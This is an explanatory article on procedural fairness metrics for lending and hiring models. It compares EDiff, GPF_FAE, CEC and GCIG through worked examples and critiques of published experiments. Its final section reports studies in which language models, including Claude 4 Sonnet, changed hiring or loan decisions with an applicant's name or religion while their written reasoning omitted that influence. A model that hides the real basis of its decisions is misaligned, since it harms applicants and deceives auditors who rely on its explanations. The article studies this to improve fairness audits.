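The first part is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The second is the demographic parity gap, and the third is EDiff. F1 depends on counts of yes-or-no predictions, which don't change smoothly with the network's weights. The researchers therefore used AnyLoss, a method that pushes each predicted probability toward 0 or 1 along a smooth curve. At one of the settings they tried, a probability of 0.6 becomes about 0.92.

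The EDiff part takes the most computation because the network changes in every round of training, so its attributions have to be recalculated. Standard SHAP software would have to estimate them afresh for each person. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had trained a second network that takes a person's record and returns all the attributions in a single pass. On three datasets, a standard estimator needed between 1,200 and 2,000 calls to the model to reach the same accuracy.

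The second network doesn't need correct Shapley values to learn from. In each step, the program draws a random set of inputs $S$ and penalises the explainer by

$$\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\Big)^2$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known and $\hat\phi_i$ is the explainer's estimate for input $i$. For the level-2 applicant from A, learning the income alone lowers the expected score under the bonus rule from 2.7 to 2.5, so an estimate of −0.2 for income has no penalty. If the program draws the sets with the right probabilities and the estimates add up to the full prediction, the best possible explainer returns exact Shapley values.

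Germino and colleagues trained the two networks together, updating the explainer and then the classifier in each round. The classifier could therefore learn to exploit the explainer's mistakes instead of treating people more alike, and the explainer's error fell in only five of the nine datasets. Because of this risk, the researchers measured the final EDiff with a separate explainer fitted to the finished classifier, and EDiff still improved.

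They saved more time by calculating explanations for only part of the training data, starting with 5% and rising to 10%, 20% and then 50%. On the largest dataset, this cut the time to train one model from 9.5 seconds to 1.4, compared with 0.07 seconds for ordinary training.

EDiff also depends on how the explainer treats missing inputs. By default, FastSHAP uses the version of Shapley values that can give credit to an input the model never uses, and the lender's common rule then has an EDiff of 0.4. FastSHAP also works with the version that treats inputs as independent, which gives an EDiff of 0. An auditor who doesn't specify the version could therefore report unequal treatment by a rule that ignores group.

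### Comparison with outcome methods

The experiments used nine datasets, ranging in size from 173 diabetes patients to 60,420 people in the Dutch census. Three datasets had two protected attributes, which the researchers tested one at a time, making 12 tasks. They repeated each task with ten different splits of the data into training and test sets.

The five rival methods all aim at equal outcomes:

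- Hardt and colleagues' method sets separate cut-offs for each group after training.
- A 2018 method by Agarwal and colleagues trains a classifier under a limit on outcome gaps.
- Feldman and colleagues' method alters the inputs before training so that they reveal less about group.
- xFAIR replaces the protected attribute in the test data with a value predicted from the other inputs.
- Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's predictions.

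The table shows average ranks among nine methods, where 1 is best. It omits one, the three-part loss without the time-saving samples, whose ranks were nearly the same as with them.

| Method | F1 | Parity gap | EDiff | GPF_FAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 | 4.72 |
| Hardt | 7.75 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 5.38 |
| Agarwal | 5.09 | 3.91 | 6.96 | 4.57 |
| Feldman | 2.29 | 6.50 | 5.12 | 4.74 |
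| xFAIR | 5.60 | 6.13 | 5.47 | 4.47 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.08 | 6.43 | 7.45 | 6.77 |
| EDiff only | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 | 6.53 |
| Three-part loss | 4.11 | 3.91 | 3.15 | 4.15 |

Agarwal's method is the clearest example of better outcomes with a worse process. It ranked far ahead of ordinary training on parity but behind it on EDiff. Germino and colleagues describe adversarial debiasing the same way, but in their tests it hardly improved parity and also did badly on EDiff. The other three rival methods ranked better than ordinary training on EDiff, so training for equal outcomes doesn't always make explanations depend more on group.

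The results for GCIG are similarly mixed. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Agarwal's method cut the equalized odds gap on the Adult data from 0.142 to 0.061 but raised the explanation gap from 0.191 to 0.245. It reduced both gaps on the bank data. Across 140 trained models, the outcome gap explained only about 6% of the variation in the explanation gap.

The three-part loss came first in the table on GPF_FAE and second or third on the other three measures. To test whether this made it a good compromise, Germino and colleagues considered every way of dividing the weight among F1, parity and EDiff. Their method had the best weighted score for 59% of the divisions, compared with 17% for Feldman's, the next best.

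The 59% figure overstates the advantage. None of the competing methods was designed to reduce EDiff, one of the three goals. The comparison also left out ordinary training, which had the best F1 rank and would presumably have won when F1 had most of the weight. The figure is also calculated as if every division of weight among the goals were equally likely, although a real lender wouldn't choose its priorities at random.

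### Two law-school models

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so Germino and colleagues looked at two models that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam at the first attempt. They chose the models with the best and worst EDiff from one run, with sex as the protected attribute:

| Model | Parity gap | EDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part loss | 0.0027 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.0003 | 0.43 |

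Each model predicted success for men and women at almost exactly the same rate, but EDiff was about 14 times as high in the second model. According to the second model's attributions, being male lowered a student's predicted chance of success, which offset men's advantage on other inputs.

The researchers warn that a law school using such a model could require women to have better grades than men. But their attributions suggest that this model penalizes being male, so men would need the better grades. The concern still holds, because either group could face a higher standard while overall rates stayed equal.

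The tiny parity gaps are also weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because about eight students in this dataset passed for every one who failed. A model that predicted success for nearly everyone would be fairly accurate and have almost no gap.

### A model that gives everyone the same answer

In the extreme case, a useless model that gives everybody the same score gets perfect scores on all three fairness metrics. Its attributions, EDiff and parity gap are all zero, and its GPF_FAE is 1 because the explanations for the two groups are identical.

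Germino and colleagues included F1 in the loss to prevent this, but F1 gives only weak protection when most labels are positive. A model that predicted that every law student would pass would have an F1 score of about 0.94, because it would be right 89% of the time and would identify everyone who passed. A better check here is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen student who passed above one who failed, with ties counting as half. The constant model gives every student the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

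In another experiment, the researchers trained networks with every combination of the three parts of the loss. These are some of the average ranks among the eight versions they compared:

| Parts of the loss | F1 | EDiff | GPF_FAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.07 | 7.28 | 4.21 |
| F1 and parity | 2.53 | 6.11 | 4.17 |
| F1 and EDiff | 3.50 | 5.32 | 4.66 |
| All three | 4.17 | 4.62 | 3.47 |
| Parity | 6.11 | 2.23 | 5.18 |
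| EDiff | 6.80 | 3.82 | 5.75 |
| Parity and EDiff | 6.67 | 2.08 | 5.05 |

The three versions trained without F1 ranked best on EDiff and worst on F1. Training on parity alone produced a better EDiff rank than training on EDiff alone. This is probably because a network not trained to be accurate can score well on either fairness measure by responding less to all its inputs.

This makes the success of the three-part loss harder to interpret. The network trained with it ranked better on EDiff than the network trained on F1 alone, but worse on F1. Some of the improvement may have come from treating the groups more alike and some from weaker predictions, and the ranks don't show how much each contributed. A better comparison would use models with the same accuracy.

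### Disagreement with GPF_FAE

The network trained on EDiff alone ranked first of nine on EDiff and second worst on GPF_FAE. In the comparison of losses, it ranked last on GPF_FAE. Germino and colleagues report these ranks but do not discuss the conflict between the two metrics, which are both supposed to measure procedural fairness.

Part of the explanation may be that EDiff measures the size of a difference, while GPF_FAE measures how easily a test can detect it. Suppose the lender keeps its bonus rule but divides all scores and the cut-off by 100. Every attribution shrinks by the same factor, so EDiff falls from 1 to 0.01. The group attributions of matched people still always differ in the same direction, so the permutation test still detects the difference and GPF_FAE stays close to 0. A network with very weak but systematic preferences could produce the same pair of results.

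The metrics can also disagree in the other direction, as when the lender gives its extra point to members of B in the north and members of A in the south:

| Lender's rule | EDiff | GPF_FAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus rule | 1 | near 0, fails |
| Bonus rule, scores divided by 100 | 0.01 | near 0, fails |
| Bonus for B in the north and A in the south | 1 | passes |
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 1, passes |

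GPF_FAE does not detect the regional bonuses because they cancel out within each group. EDiff takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging, so the bonuses can't cancel out.

The comparisons also differ. Wang and colleagues compare real people, whose other inputs may not match exactly, whereas EDiff compares records that are identical except for group. A model that relies heavily on inputs associated with group could therefore do well on EDiff and badly on GPF_FAE. The published ranks don't show how much each of these reasons contributed. An auditor who calculates only one metric could miss a problem that the other would reveal.

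### A bonus by postcode

The most serious weakness of EDiff is that it can miss unfairness that operates through proxies. Suppose everyone in B and nobody in A lives in a certain postcode, and the lender gives the bonus point for the postcode instead of the group. Every applicant gets the same score and decision as under the bonus rule. But changing the group in a record leaves the postcode as it was, so the score and its attributions stay the same. EDiff therefore falls from 1 to 0 when inputs are treated as independent.

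Popoola and Sheppard call this "correlation laundering", meaning that a proxy receives the attribution that would otherwise go to the protected attribute. For the same reason, any model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input has a perfect EDiff, no matter how strongly its other inputs reveal group membership. GPF_FAE would detect the problem with this particular lender, because nobody in A has the postcode and so every matched pair differs on it.

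FastSHAP's default version might detect the postcode bonus too, because group reveals the postcode and would get some of the credit for the bonus. But that version also gives the common rule an EDiff of 0.4. An auditor who switches to the default version to catch proxies will also flag a lender that applies one income standard to everyone.

Other researchers had described the problem before EDiff existed. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) used Lipton and colleagues' invented hiring data, where the model's only inputs are work experience and hair length, so there is no sex input to switch. They paired the women with men so that the total difference between partners was as small as possible, and looked for pairs in which the model hired only one partner. The women who did better than their partners tended to have much longer hair than the women who did worse, which suggested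 that the model was penalising short-haired women.

FlipTest allows partners to differ on proxies, but it too can miss problems. Because A is richer, the closest overall pairing matches 20 people from A at level 2 with people from B at level 1, and 20 from A at level 3 with people from B at level 2. Under the postcode bonus, both members of every pair get the same decision, so FlipTest finds no difference. Black and colleagues treat their results as a starting point for investigation, since a difference between partners may also be justified.

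Switching one attribute can also create records of people who are unlikely or impossible. In the Adult data, changing a married man's sex without changing his relationship produces a woman listed as a "husband". *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* makes the same objection to changing someone's race while keeping their postcode, because segregation makes some combinations rare or absent. The model was trained on few or no such records, so its explanations for them may not reflect how it treats real applicants. In the postcode example, all 200 altered copies are such records.

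## Same decision, different reasons in lending data, 2026

In May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard proposed a metric for lending, the Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC) score, in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* The method pairs each applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has similar finances, then measures how much the model's explanations for the two people differ. Using real applicants avoids the unlikely records created by changing only a person's group in the data.

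### Matching on finances

The auditor first decides which inputs are financial. An input qualifies if it reflects a person's ability to repay, the law allows lenders to use it, and it is not a strong proxy for the protected attribute. Income, credit score and existing debts qualify, but a home postcode is too close a proxy for race. The auditor keeps the other inputs in the model but does not use them for matching.

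Each applicant's partner is the person in the training data who belongs to the other group, has the same true label and is closest on the financial inputs. The auditor can reject a pair if the two people are too different.

The rule about labels is meant to exclude real differences in risk. If both people repaid their loans, a gap between their explanations should not come from one being a worse borrower. But many datasets record the lender's past decision instead of repayment.

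Matching applicants on past decisions can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approved applicants from group A at income level 2 or above but required level 3 from group B. An applicant from B refused at level 2 has no refused counterpart in A with the same income, so the nearest match is someone from A at level 1. A model that copies the lender refuses both, and the pair counts as having the same decision, although an applicant from A at level 2 would have got the loan.

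### One reference for both people

CEC uses integrated gradients, which measure each input's contribution starting from a reference input. In the paper's example of how the choice of reference can create a false difference, an applicant from one group earns $60,000 and a partner from the other group earns $62,000. The groups' average incomes are $50,000 and $55,000, and the model adds one point per $1,000 of income for everybody.

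| Reference income | Applicant on $60,000 | Partner on $62,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own average | +10 | +7 | 3 |
| $50,000 for both | +10 | +12 | −2 |

With separate references, the partner appears to get less credit for a higher income, even though the model gives every dollar the same weight. The difference of 3 combines −2 from the incomes and +5 from the references. With a shared reference, only the −2 from the incomes remains.

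The paper proves the same thing for any input, provided the model's gradients are roughly constant along the lines from the reference to the two people. Under that assumption, the model already gives the input the same weight for both people. The proof therefore describes a fair model's attributions, which still differ whenever the two people's inputs differ.

For each pair, the shared reference is the average of everyone with the first applicant's group and label. If $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the two people's lists of attributions, the score is

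$$\mathrm{CEC}(x,\tilde x)=\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}-\frac{\tilde e}{\lVert \tilde e\rVert}\right\rVert=\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

Dividing each list by its length leaves only its direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The score is 0 if the directions are the same, 0.38 at 45 degrees, 0.71 at a right angle and 1 if they are opposite. A model's score is the average of the scores for all pairs.

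### Four kinds of pair

The paper sorts pairs by whether the two people get the same prediction and whether the model reasons about them in the same way:

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | Fully fair | Hidden bias |
| Different prediction | Outcome unfair | Severely unfair |

Outcome metrics can detect the cases in the bottom row. The paper mainly studies the top right-hand cell, where two people get the same decision for different reasons.

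Suppose an auditor of the lender can exactly match everyone on income and counts any difference in attributions. Under the bonus rule, pairs at levels 1 and 3, which cover 80% of applicants, show hidden bias. Pairs at level 2 are severely unfair, because only the applicant from B gets the loan. Under the common rule, every pair is "fully fair", although the groups' approval rates are 60% and 40%.

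The label "outcome unfair" can also mislead. If the lender in the income example approves everyone who earns at least $61,000, it refuses the applicant on $60,000 and approves the partner on $62,000. The pair would be labeled "outcome unfair", although the lender applied the same rule to both people and the difference in income explains the result.

The table requires a cut-off for how large a score counts as different reasoning, but the paper doesn't state the number. It describes methods with average scores of about 0.29 as near the boundary, which suggests a cut-off of roughly 0.3, or an angle of 35 degrees.

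### The experiments

The researchers used the German credit and Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute in both, and two other datasets:

- *Synthetic data*: 10,000 records with ten financial inputs, five proxies and five inputs of pure noise. The labels depend only on the financial inputs, which are unrelated to group.
- *Mortgages*: American applications from 2024, published under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, with applicants divided into white and non-white.

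They trained a network to be accurate, to have equal error rates and to have a low CEC score, with equal weight on each goal:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + L_{\text{odds}} + L_{\mathrm{CEC}}$$

The second term adds up the squared gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and the third averages the squared CEC scores of the pairs. Training took about three to five times as long as usual.

The six alternatives were ordinary training, the methods of Hardt, Agarwal and Feldman, adversarial debiasing, and a 2019 method by Cotter and colleagues that trains under a limit on outcome gaps. The researchers divided each dataset into five parts, or folds, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. These are averages over the five tests, where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates:

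| Dataset | Training | AUC | Equalized odds gap | CEC score | Same decision, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.210 | 0.559 | 67.9% |
| | Hardt | 0.569 | 0.182 | 0.547 | 91.6% |
| | With CEC | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 17.1% |
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.907 | 0.124 | 0.478 | 67.8% |
| | Hardt | 0.771 | 0.351 | 0.602 | 92.1% |
| | With CEC | 0.876 | 0.062 | 0.083 | 1.0% |
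| Mortgages | Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.360 | 50.7% |
| | Hardt | 0.805 | 0.065 | 0.398 | 49.7% |
| | With CEC | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.159 | 1.0% |
| Synthetic | Ordinary | 0.992 | 0.049 | 0.293 | 38.9% |
| | Hardt | 0.582 | 0.596 | 0.601 | 98.5% |
| | With CEC | 0.996 | 0.019 | 0.275 | 30.0% |

Training with CEC gave the lowest CEC score on all four datasets. On German credit, the average score fell from the equivalent of a 68-degree angle to the equivalent of a 24-degree angle.

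On German credit, the share of people who had the same decision as their partner but different reasoning rose from 67.9% to 91.6% with Hardt's method, but the reasoning did not become much more unequal overall. After ordinary training, about another 24% of people had both a different decision and different reasoning from their partners, so about 92% already had different reasoning before the correction. About the same share had it afterwards. The correction made the decisions match and left the reasoning as it was, so an outcome audit could no longer detect pairs it could have caught before.

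On the other three datasets, Hardt's method widened the equalized odds gap, which it is meant to reduce. On the synthetic dataset, the gap rose from 0.049 to 0.596. Those runs are poor evidence about what happens when an outcome correction works. Agarwal's method on Adult is a better example. It cut the gap from 0.124 to 0.048, while the CEC score rose from 0.478 to 0.600 and AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.742.

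The mortgage results also need care because an AUC of 0.998 is extraordinarily high for credit decisions. Mortgage records include fields, such as the interest rate, that lenders normally complete only for approved loans. If the network had access to a field like that, its explanations would reflect the leaked decision more than how a lender weighs an application.

The paper also gives the final mortgage score as 0.26 in its text but 0.159 in its table. The researchers suggest that CEC training made less difference on mortgages because regulators have already removed the most obvious bias from American lending. By the table's figures, though, the score fell by 56% on mortgages and 63% on German credit, so there is little difference to explain.

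The paper also compares the methods on F1, the equalized odds gap and the CEC score. No other method beat the CEC-trained network on all three measures in any of the 20 combinations of dataset and fold. Ordinary training came next, unbeaten in 13. But a method with the lowest CEC score can't lose on all three measures, however inaccurate it is, so this comparison adds little information beyond the scores. The paper acknowledges that its method has a structural advantage here.

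### Approving everybody

The researchers trained four versions of the network on German credit to see what each part of the loss contributed:

| Parts of the loss | F1 | Equalized odds gap | CEC score | Same decision, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.8205 | 0.2615 | 0.5784 | 70.5% |
| Prediction and odds | 0.8401 | 0.3460 | 0.5700 | 71.4% |
| Prediction and CEC | 0.8235 | 0.0000 | 0.2329 | 21.0% |
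| All three | 0.8352 | 0.0696 | 0.2360 | 23.3% |

Adding CEC alone eliminated the outcome gap. The researchers took this as a sign that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, "from which outcome fairness follows naturally".

There is a simpler explanation. Germino and colleagues list the ratio between the two labels in this dataset as 2.33 to 1, so about 70% of the borrowers are good risks. A lender that approves everybody finds all the good borrowers and is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is

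$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7+1} = 0.8235$$

The network trained on prediction and CEC has exactly this F1. Approving everyone also makes both groups' error rates identical, so the equalized odds gap is 0. The network had therefore almost certainly come to approve every applicant.

The second row is no better evidence for the opposite claim, that training for fair outcomes leaves hidden bias in place. The share with hidden bias stayed about the same, but adding the odds penalty widened the odds gap from 0.26 to 0.35, so the outcomes had not become fairer.

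The main German result probably has some of the same problem. Its network had an F1 of 0.815 and a parity gap of only 0.009, so it too may have approved nearly everyone. With an AUC of 0.693, it still ranked good borrowers above bad ones more often than not, so its attributions carried some information. A lender would have to move the cut-off to use it to decide whom to refuse, and the outcome gaps might then return.

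The Adult dataset provides stronger evidence. The CEC score fell from 0.478 to 0.083, while AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.876. The network was not simply giving everyone the same answer, because that would have made the parity gap zero, and a gap of 0.083 remained.

### Equal weights, unequal scores

A model can have a high CEC score without treating the groups differently. The paper accepts that such a model can score above 0 because matched partners are never exactly alike. It says that the quality of the matches limits how far above 0 the score can be, but this limit is looser than it sounds.

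With income as the only input and a reference of $50,000, the earlier applicants on $60,000 and $62,000 have attributions of +10 and +12. Both point the same way, so the score is 0. With a reference of $61,000, the attributions are −1 and +1, and the score is 1, the worst possible. The model, the people and the quality of the match are the same in both cases. Exactly opposite attributions are rare when a model has many inputs, but someone near the average on most of them has small attributions, so a small difference between matched partners can greatly change the attributions' direction.

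Inputs that were not used for matching cause a more common problem. Suppose two matched partners have identical finances, but only one has a university degree. The model gives both 10 points for income and gives anyone with a degree another 10. Relative to a reference with no degree, the attributions are (10, 0) and (10, 10). The angle between them is 45 degrees and the score is 0.38, above the likely cut-off of 0.3, so the pair counts as hidden bias even though the model applies the same rule to everyone.

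On the Adult dataset, the researchers matched people on occupation, working hours, and capital gains and losses. They left out education and marital status because these might be proxies. On German credit, they matched borrowers on seven inputs, which were the size and length of the loan, the instalment rate, time at the current address, age, number of existing loans and number of dependants. The dataset also records credit history, savings and current account, which a lender has good reason to consider, and two matched borrowers can differ on all three.

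CEC training can lower the score by making the network rely less on unmatched inputs. Most people would call that an improvement when the input is marital status, but when it is credit history, the lender loses useful information and it is unclear whether the lower score means the decisions are fairer.

The synthetic data can be used as a check because the correct rule is known and ignores group. An ordinary network learned that rule almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.992, yet its CEC score was 0.293 and it had "hidden bias" towards 38.9% of people. It may have used the proxies a little, but imperfect matching could account for nearly all of the score, because it is hard to find a close match on ten unrelated inputs, even with about 2,000 candidates. If the inputs follow independent bell curves and the rule weighs them equally, a rough calculation gives a score of about 0.28 for a model that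 treats everyone alike. Training with CEC lowered the score only to 0.275.

An auditor could estimate this leftover by also pairing each person with the nearest neighbour in their own group. If those pairs scored 0.28, a score of 0.29 between groups would be no cause for concern. The experiments had no such control, so a score such as German credit's 0.559 combines, in unknown proportions, unequal treatment and ordinary differences between people. Comparing several models on the same pairs is safer but still imperfect, because models that rely on different inputs have different leftovers.

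### What scaling removes

Dividing each list of attributions by its magnitude prevents a network from improving its CEC score just by responding more weakly to every input. If a lender divides all its scores by 100, its EDiff is also divided by 100, but its CEC score stays the same.

Like GCIG, however, CEC can miss differences in the strength of attributions. Suppose a model's attributions are +10 for income and −5 for debt for one applicant, and +20 and −10 for a partner with the same finances. The CEC score is 0, even though the partner ends up 10 points above the reference and the applicant only 5, a difference that could decide who gets the loan.

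The CEC score also does not measure the size of a bonus. Under the lender's bonus rule, with the average applicant from A as the reference, the score between an applicant from A and an equally paid partner from B is 0.31 at level 1, 0.56 at level 2 and 0.49 at level 3. It is higher where income contributes less, because the bonus then makes up more of the explanation.

### Training with two references

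Two months before the CEC paper, the same researchers published *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (March 2026), which introduced FairX, a training method that uses a separate reference for each group. FairX penalises both unequal error rates and GCIG, the gap between one person's explanations from the two references. It updates the references during training but treats them as fixed when it adjusts the network's weights.

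The results for ordinary training and FairX were:

| Dataset | GCIG | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

FairX cut the explanation gap by 65% to 82% with almost no loss of F1. On Adult, the outcome gap barely changed. Across the models in the study, the correlation between the explanation gap and the outcome gap was 0.38 on German credit, 0.26 on the bank data and close to zero on Adult.

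The COMPAS row is doubtful. Its F1 of 0.967 is hard to reconcile with the 68% accuracy that Wang and colleagues' networks reached on COMPAS, and suggests that one of the inputs revealed the outcome. The researchers also tested the parts of the loss on COMPAS. Compared with ordinary training, an outcome penalty alone raised GCIG by 14%, from 0.030 to 0.034, and both penalties together lowered it by 24%. But in the main comparison, ordinary training had a GCIG of 0.193 on the same dataset.

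GCIG has a deeper problem. In the income example, income contributes 10 points for the applicant on $60,000 when the explanation starts from one group's average, and 5 when it starts from the other's. The applicant and the model's rule are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the gap between the groups' average incomes, which the CEC paper calls a confounder.

For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, Popoola and Sheppard give the penalty before rescaling as

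$$\sum_j w_j^2\,(b_{j,A}-b_{j,B})^2$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on input $j$, and $b_{j,A}$ and $b_{j,B}$ are the averages of that input among members of each group with the same label. If the lender ignores labels and uses whole-group averages, the common rule has a penalty of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, because average income levels are 2.4 and 2.0. The bonus rule has a penalty of 1.16.

The penalty ranks the two rules as expected, but it also pushes the lender to give less weight to income merely because one group is richer. The survey defends this by saying that such inputs produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification". But the formula doesn't measure whether an input predicts repayment, so it can't distinguish justified inputs from unjustified ones. Only the prediction error in the rest of the loss counters the pressure to give income less weight.

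### Five axioms

The survey proposes one principle behind all these metrics. Among people who are alike in every task-relevant input, explanations should have the same distribution in each group:

$$P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, s=A) = P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, s=B)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and $x_{\text{rel}}$ stands for the task-relevant inputs. From this principle and the existing metrics, Popoola and Sheppard draw five axioms for a fair explanation system:

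| Axiom | What it requires | Metric in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people from different groups get similar explanations | GPF_FAE |
| Counterfactual stability | An attribute flip leaves a person's explanation nearly unchanged | EDiff |
| Distributional parity | Explanations have nearly the same distribution in both groups | $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ |
| Actionability symmetry | Turning a refusal into an approval costs people in both groups the same on average | Cost of the required changes |
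| Epistemic accessibility | People in both groups can understand, contest and act on explanations equally well | None |

The survey leaves CEC out of this scheme. It fits best under process consistency, since it compares similar people from different groups.

Popoola and Sheppard call the five axioms minimal requirements for high-stakes decisions. The lender's common rule shows how they can conflict. It meets the first two, because people with equal incomes get equal explanations and flipping the attribute changes nothing. It fails distributional parity, because A is richer, so income raises scores more often in A. It also narrowly fails actionability symmetry, because a refused applicant needs to rise by an average of 1.5 income levels in A and 1.67 in B.

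The lender could meet the third axiom by ignoring income. It could also count income differently in each group, but that would violate the first axiom. An auditor has to choose between these requirements, just as the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues force a choice between outcome metrics.

Another metric in the survey, Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD), measures whether explanations are equally stable across groups. It compares how much each group's explanations change, on average, after small random changes to each person's record. On recidivism data, SHAP explanations alone showed no significant difference between groups (p = 0.96), but an average of SHAP and LIME explanations showed a clear one (p = 0.002).

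### Three metrics compared

GPF_FAE, EDiff and CEC differ most in which inputs they hold equal. CEC can detect the lender's postcode bonus, which EDiff misses, but only if the auditor already suspects postcode and leaves it out of the matching.

| | GPF_FAE | EDiff | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it forms pairs | Real people from the two groups, closest on all inputs | One person's record and a copy with only the protected attribute changed | Real people from the two groups with the same label, closest on financial inputs |
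| Attributions | Usually SHAP | FastSHAP | Integrated gradients from one shared reference |
| How it measures difference | Tests whether the two sets of explanations follow the same distribution | Adds up the average absolute change in each attribution | Halves the distance between the two lists after scaling each to length one, then averages over pairs |
| Fair result | Near 1, with 0.05 or less unfair | 0 | 0, though imperfect matches raise it |
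| Effect of dividing every score by 100 | Almost none | Falls to a hundredth | None |
| Proxies | Matches on them, so it can miss all but the strongest | Leaves them unchanged, so it can miss them entirely | Leaves out those the auditor lists, so it can detect them |
| Main source of false alarms | Too few close neighbours | Unrealistic copies, or attributions that credit unused inputs | Partners who differ on unmatched inputs |

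## Fair process and fair outcome in language models, 2023 to 2026

A firm can screen applicants by giving each résumé or loan file to a language model (a program that generates text, such as GPT-4o or Claude) and asking for a yes or no. An auditor can still compare the decisions across groups, but the process is harder to examine than that of the lender's model, which has a short list of inputs. A résumé has hundreds of words, any of which may hint at the applicant's race or sex. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of the process in the model's written reasoning or in the activity inside its network.

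### Changing the name on a résumé

The usual outcome test comes from labour economics. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers invented résumés. Those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a similar test on 14 language models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted profiles with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

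A name-swap gap is not the same as a demographic parity gap. Suppose an auditor submits the files of all 200 of the lender's applicants twice, once marked A and once marked B:

| Rule | Approved when marked A | Approved when marked B | Name-swap gap | Parity gap between the real groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 points |
| Bonus rule | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0 |

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about both rules. A name swap is an attribute flip that compares decisions instead of explanations, so it detects unequal treatment strong enough to change a decision. It can't show whether real groups with different qualifications get equal results. To address this, *PopResume* (2026) uses résumés that represent the population and splits an outcome gap into the part that comes from job-relevant qualifications and the part that comes through demographic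 proxies.

Average rates can also hide effects on individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied résumé summaries written by language models and found that changing the name on a résumé shifted some candidates' scores even where the gaps between groups vanished.

Gao and colleagues used short, bare prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps with a more realistic task. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology and told every model not to discriminate. They averaged the results over four versions of that instruction. With little context, the racial gaps in four open models stayed below 2 points. They then added Meta's name, the job locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and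 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

### What written reasoning leaves out

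In the settings where interview rates differed significantly, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, and the reasoning never acknowledged race or sex there either.

In one of these pairs, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same military career in information technology. Claude mentioned the government background and the résumé's format in both explanations. It described Williams's skills as transferable and the format as a minor issue, but included the same two points among its reasons for rejecting Baker.

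A single pair might differ by chance, but in this setting interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Only the names and pronouns had changed, so they must have caused the difference. Race and sex can therefore affect a decision even when the model doesn't mention them.

Researchers had known of such omissions since 2023, when Miles Turpin and three colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which adding text that suggested a particular answer shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning such a hint. Any short explanation has to omit something, and the rest may still be true, but in a fairness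 audit the omitted influence may be the one the auditor is looking for.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned the problem into a formal test. An influence counts as an *unverbalized bias* if it meets two conditions:

- Changing it shifts a model's decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount.
- The reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

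One study tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second.

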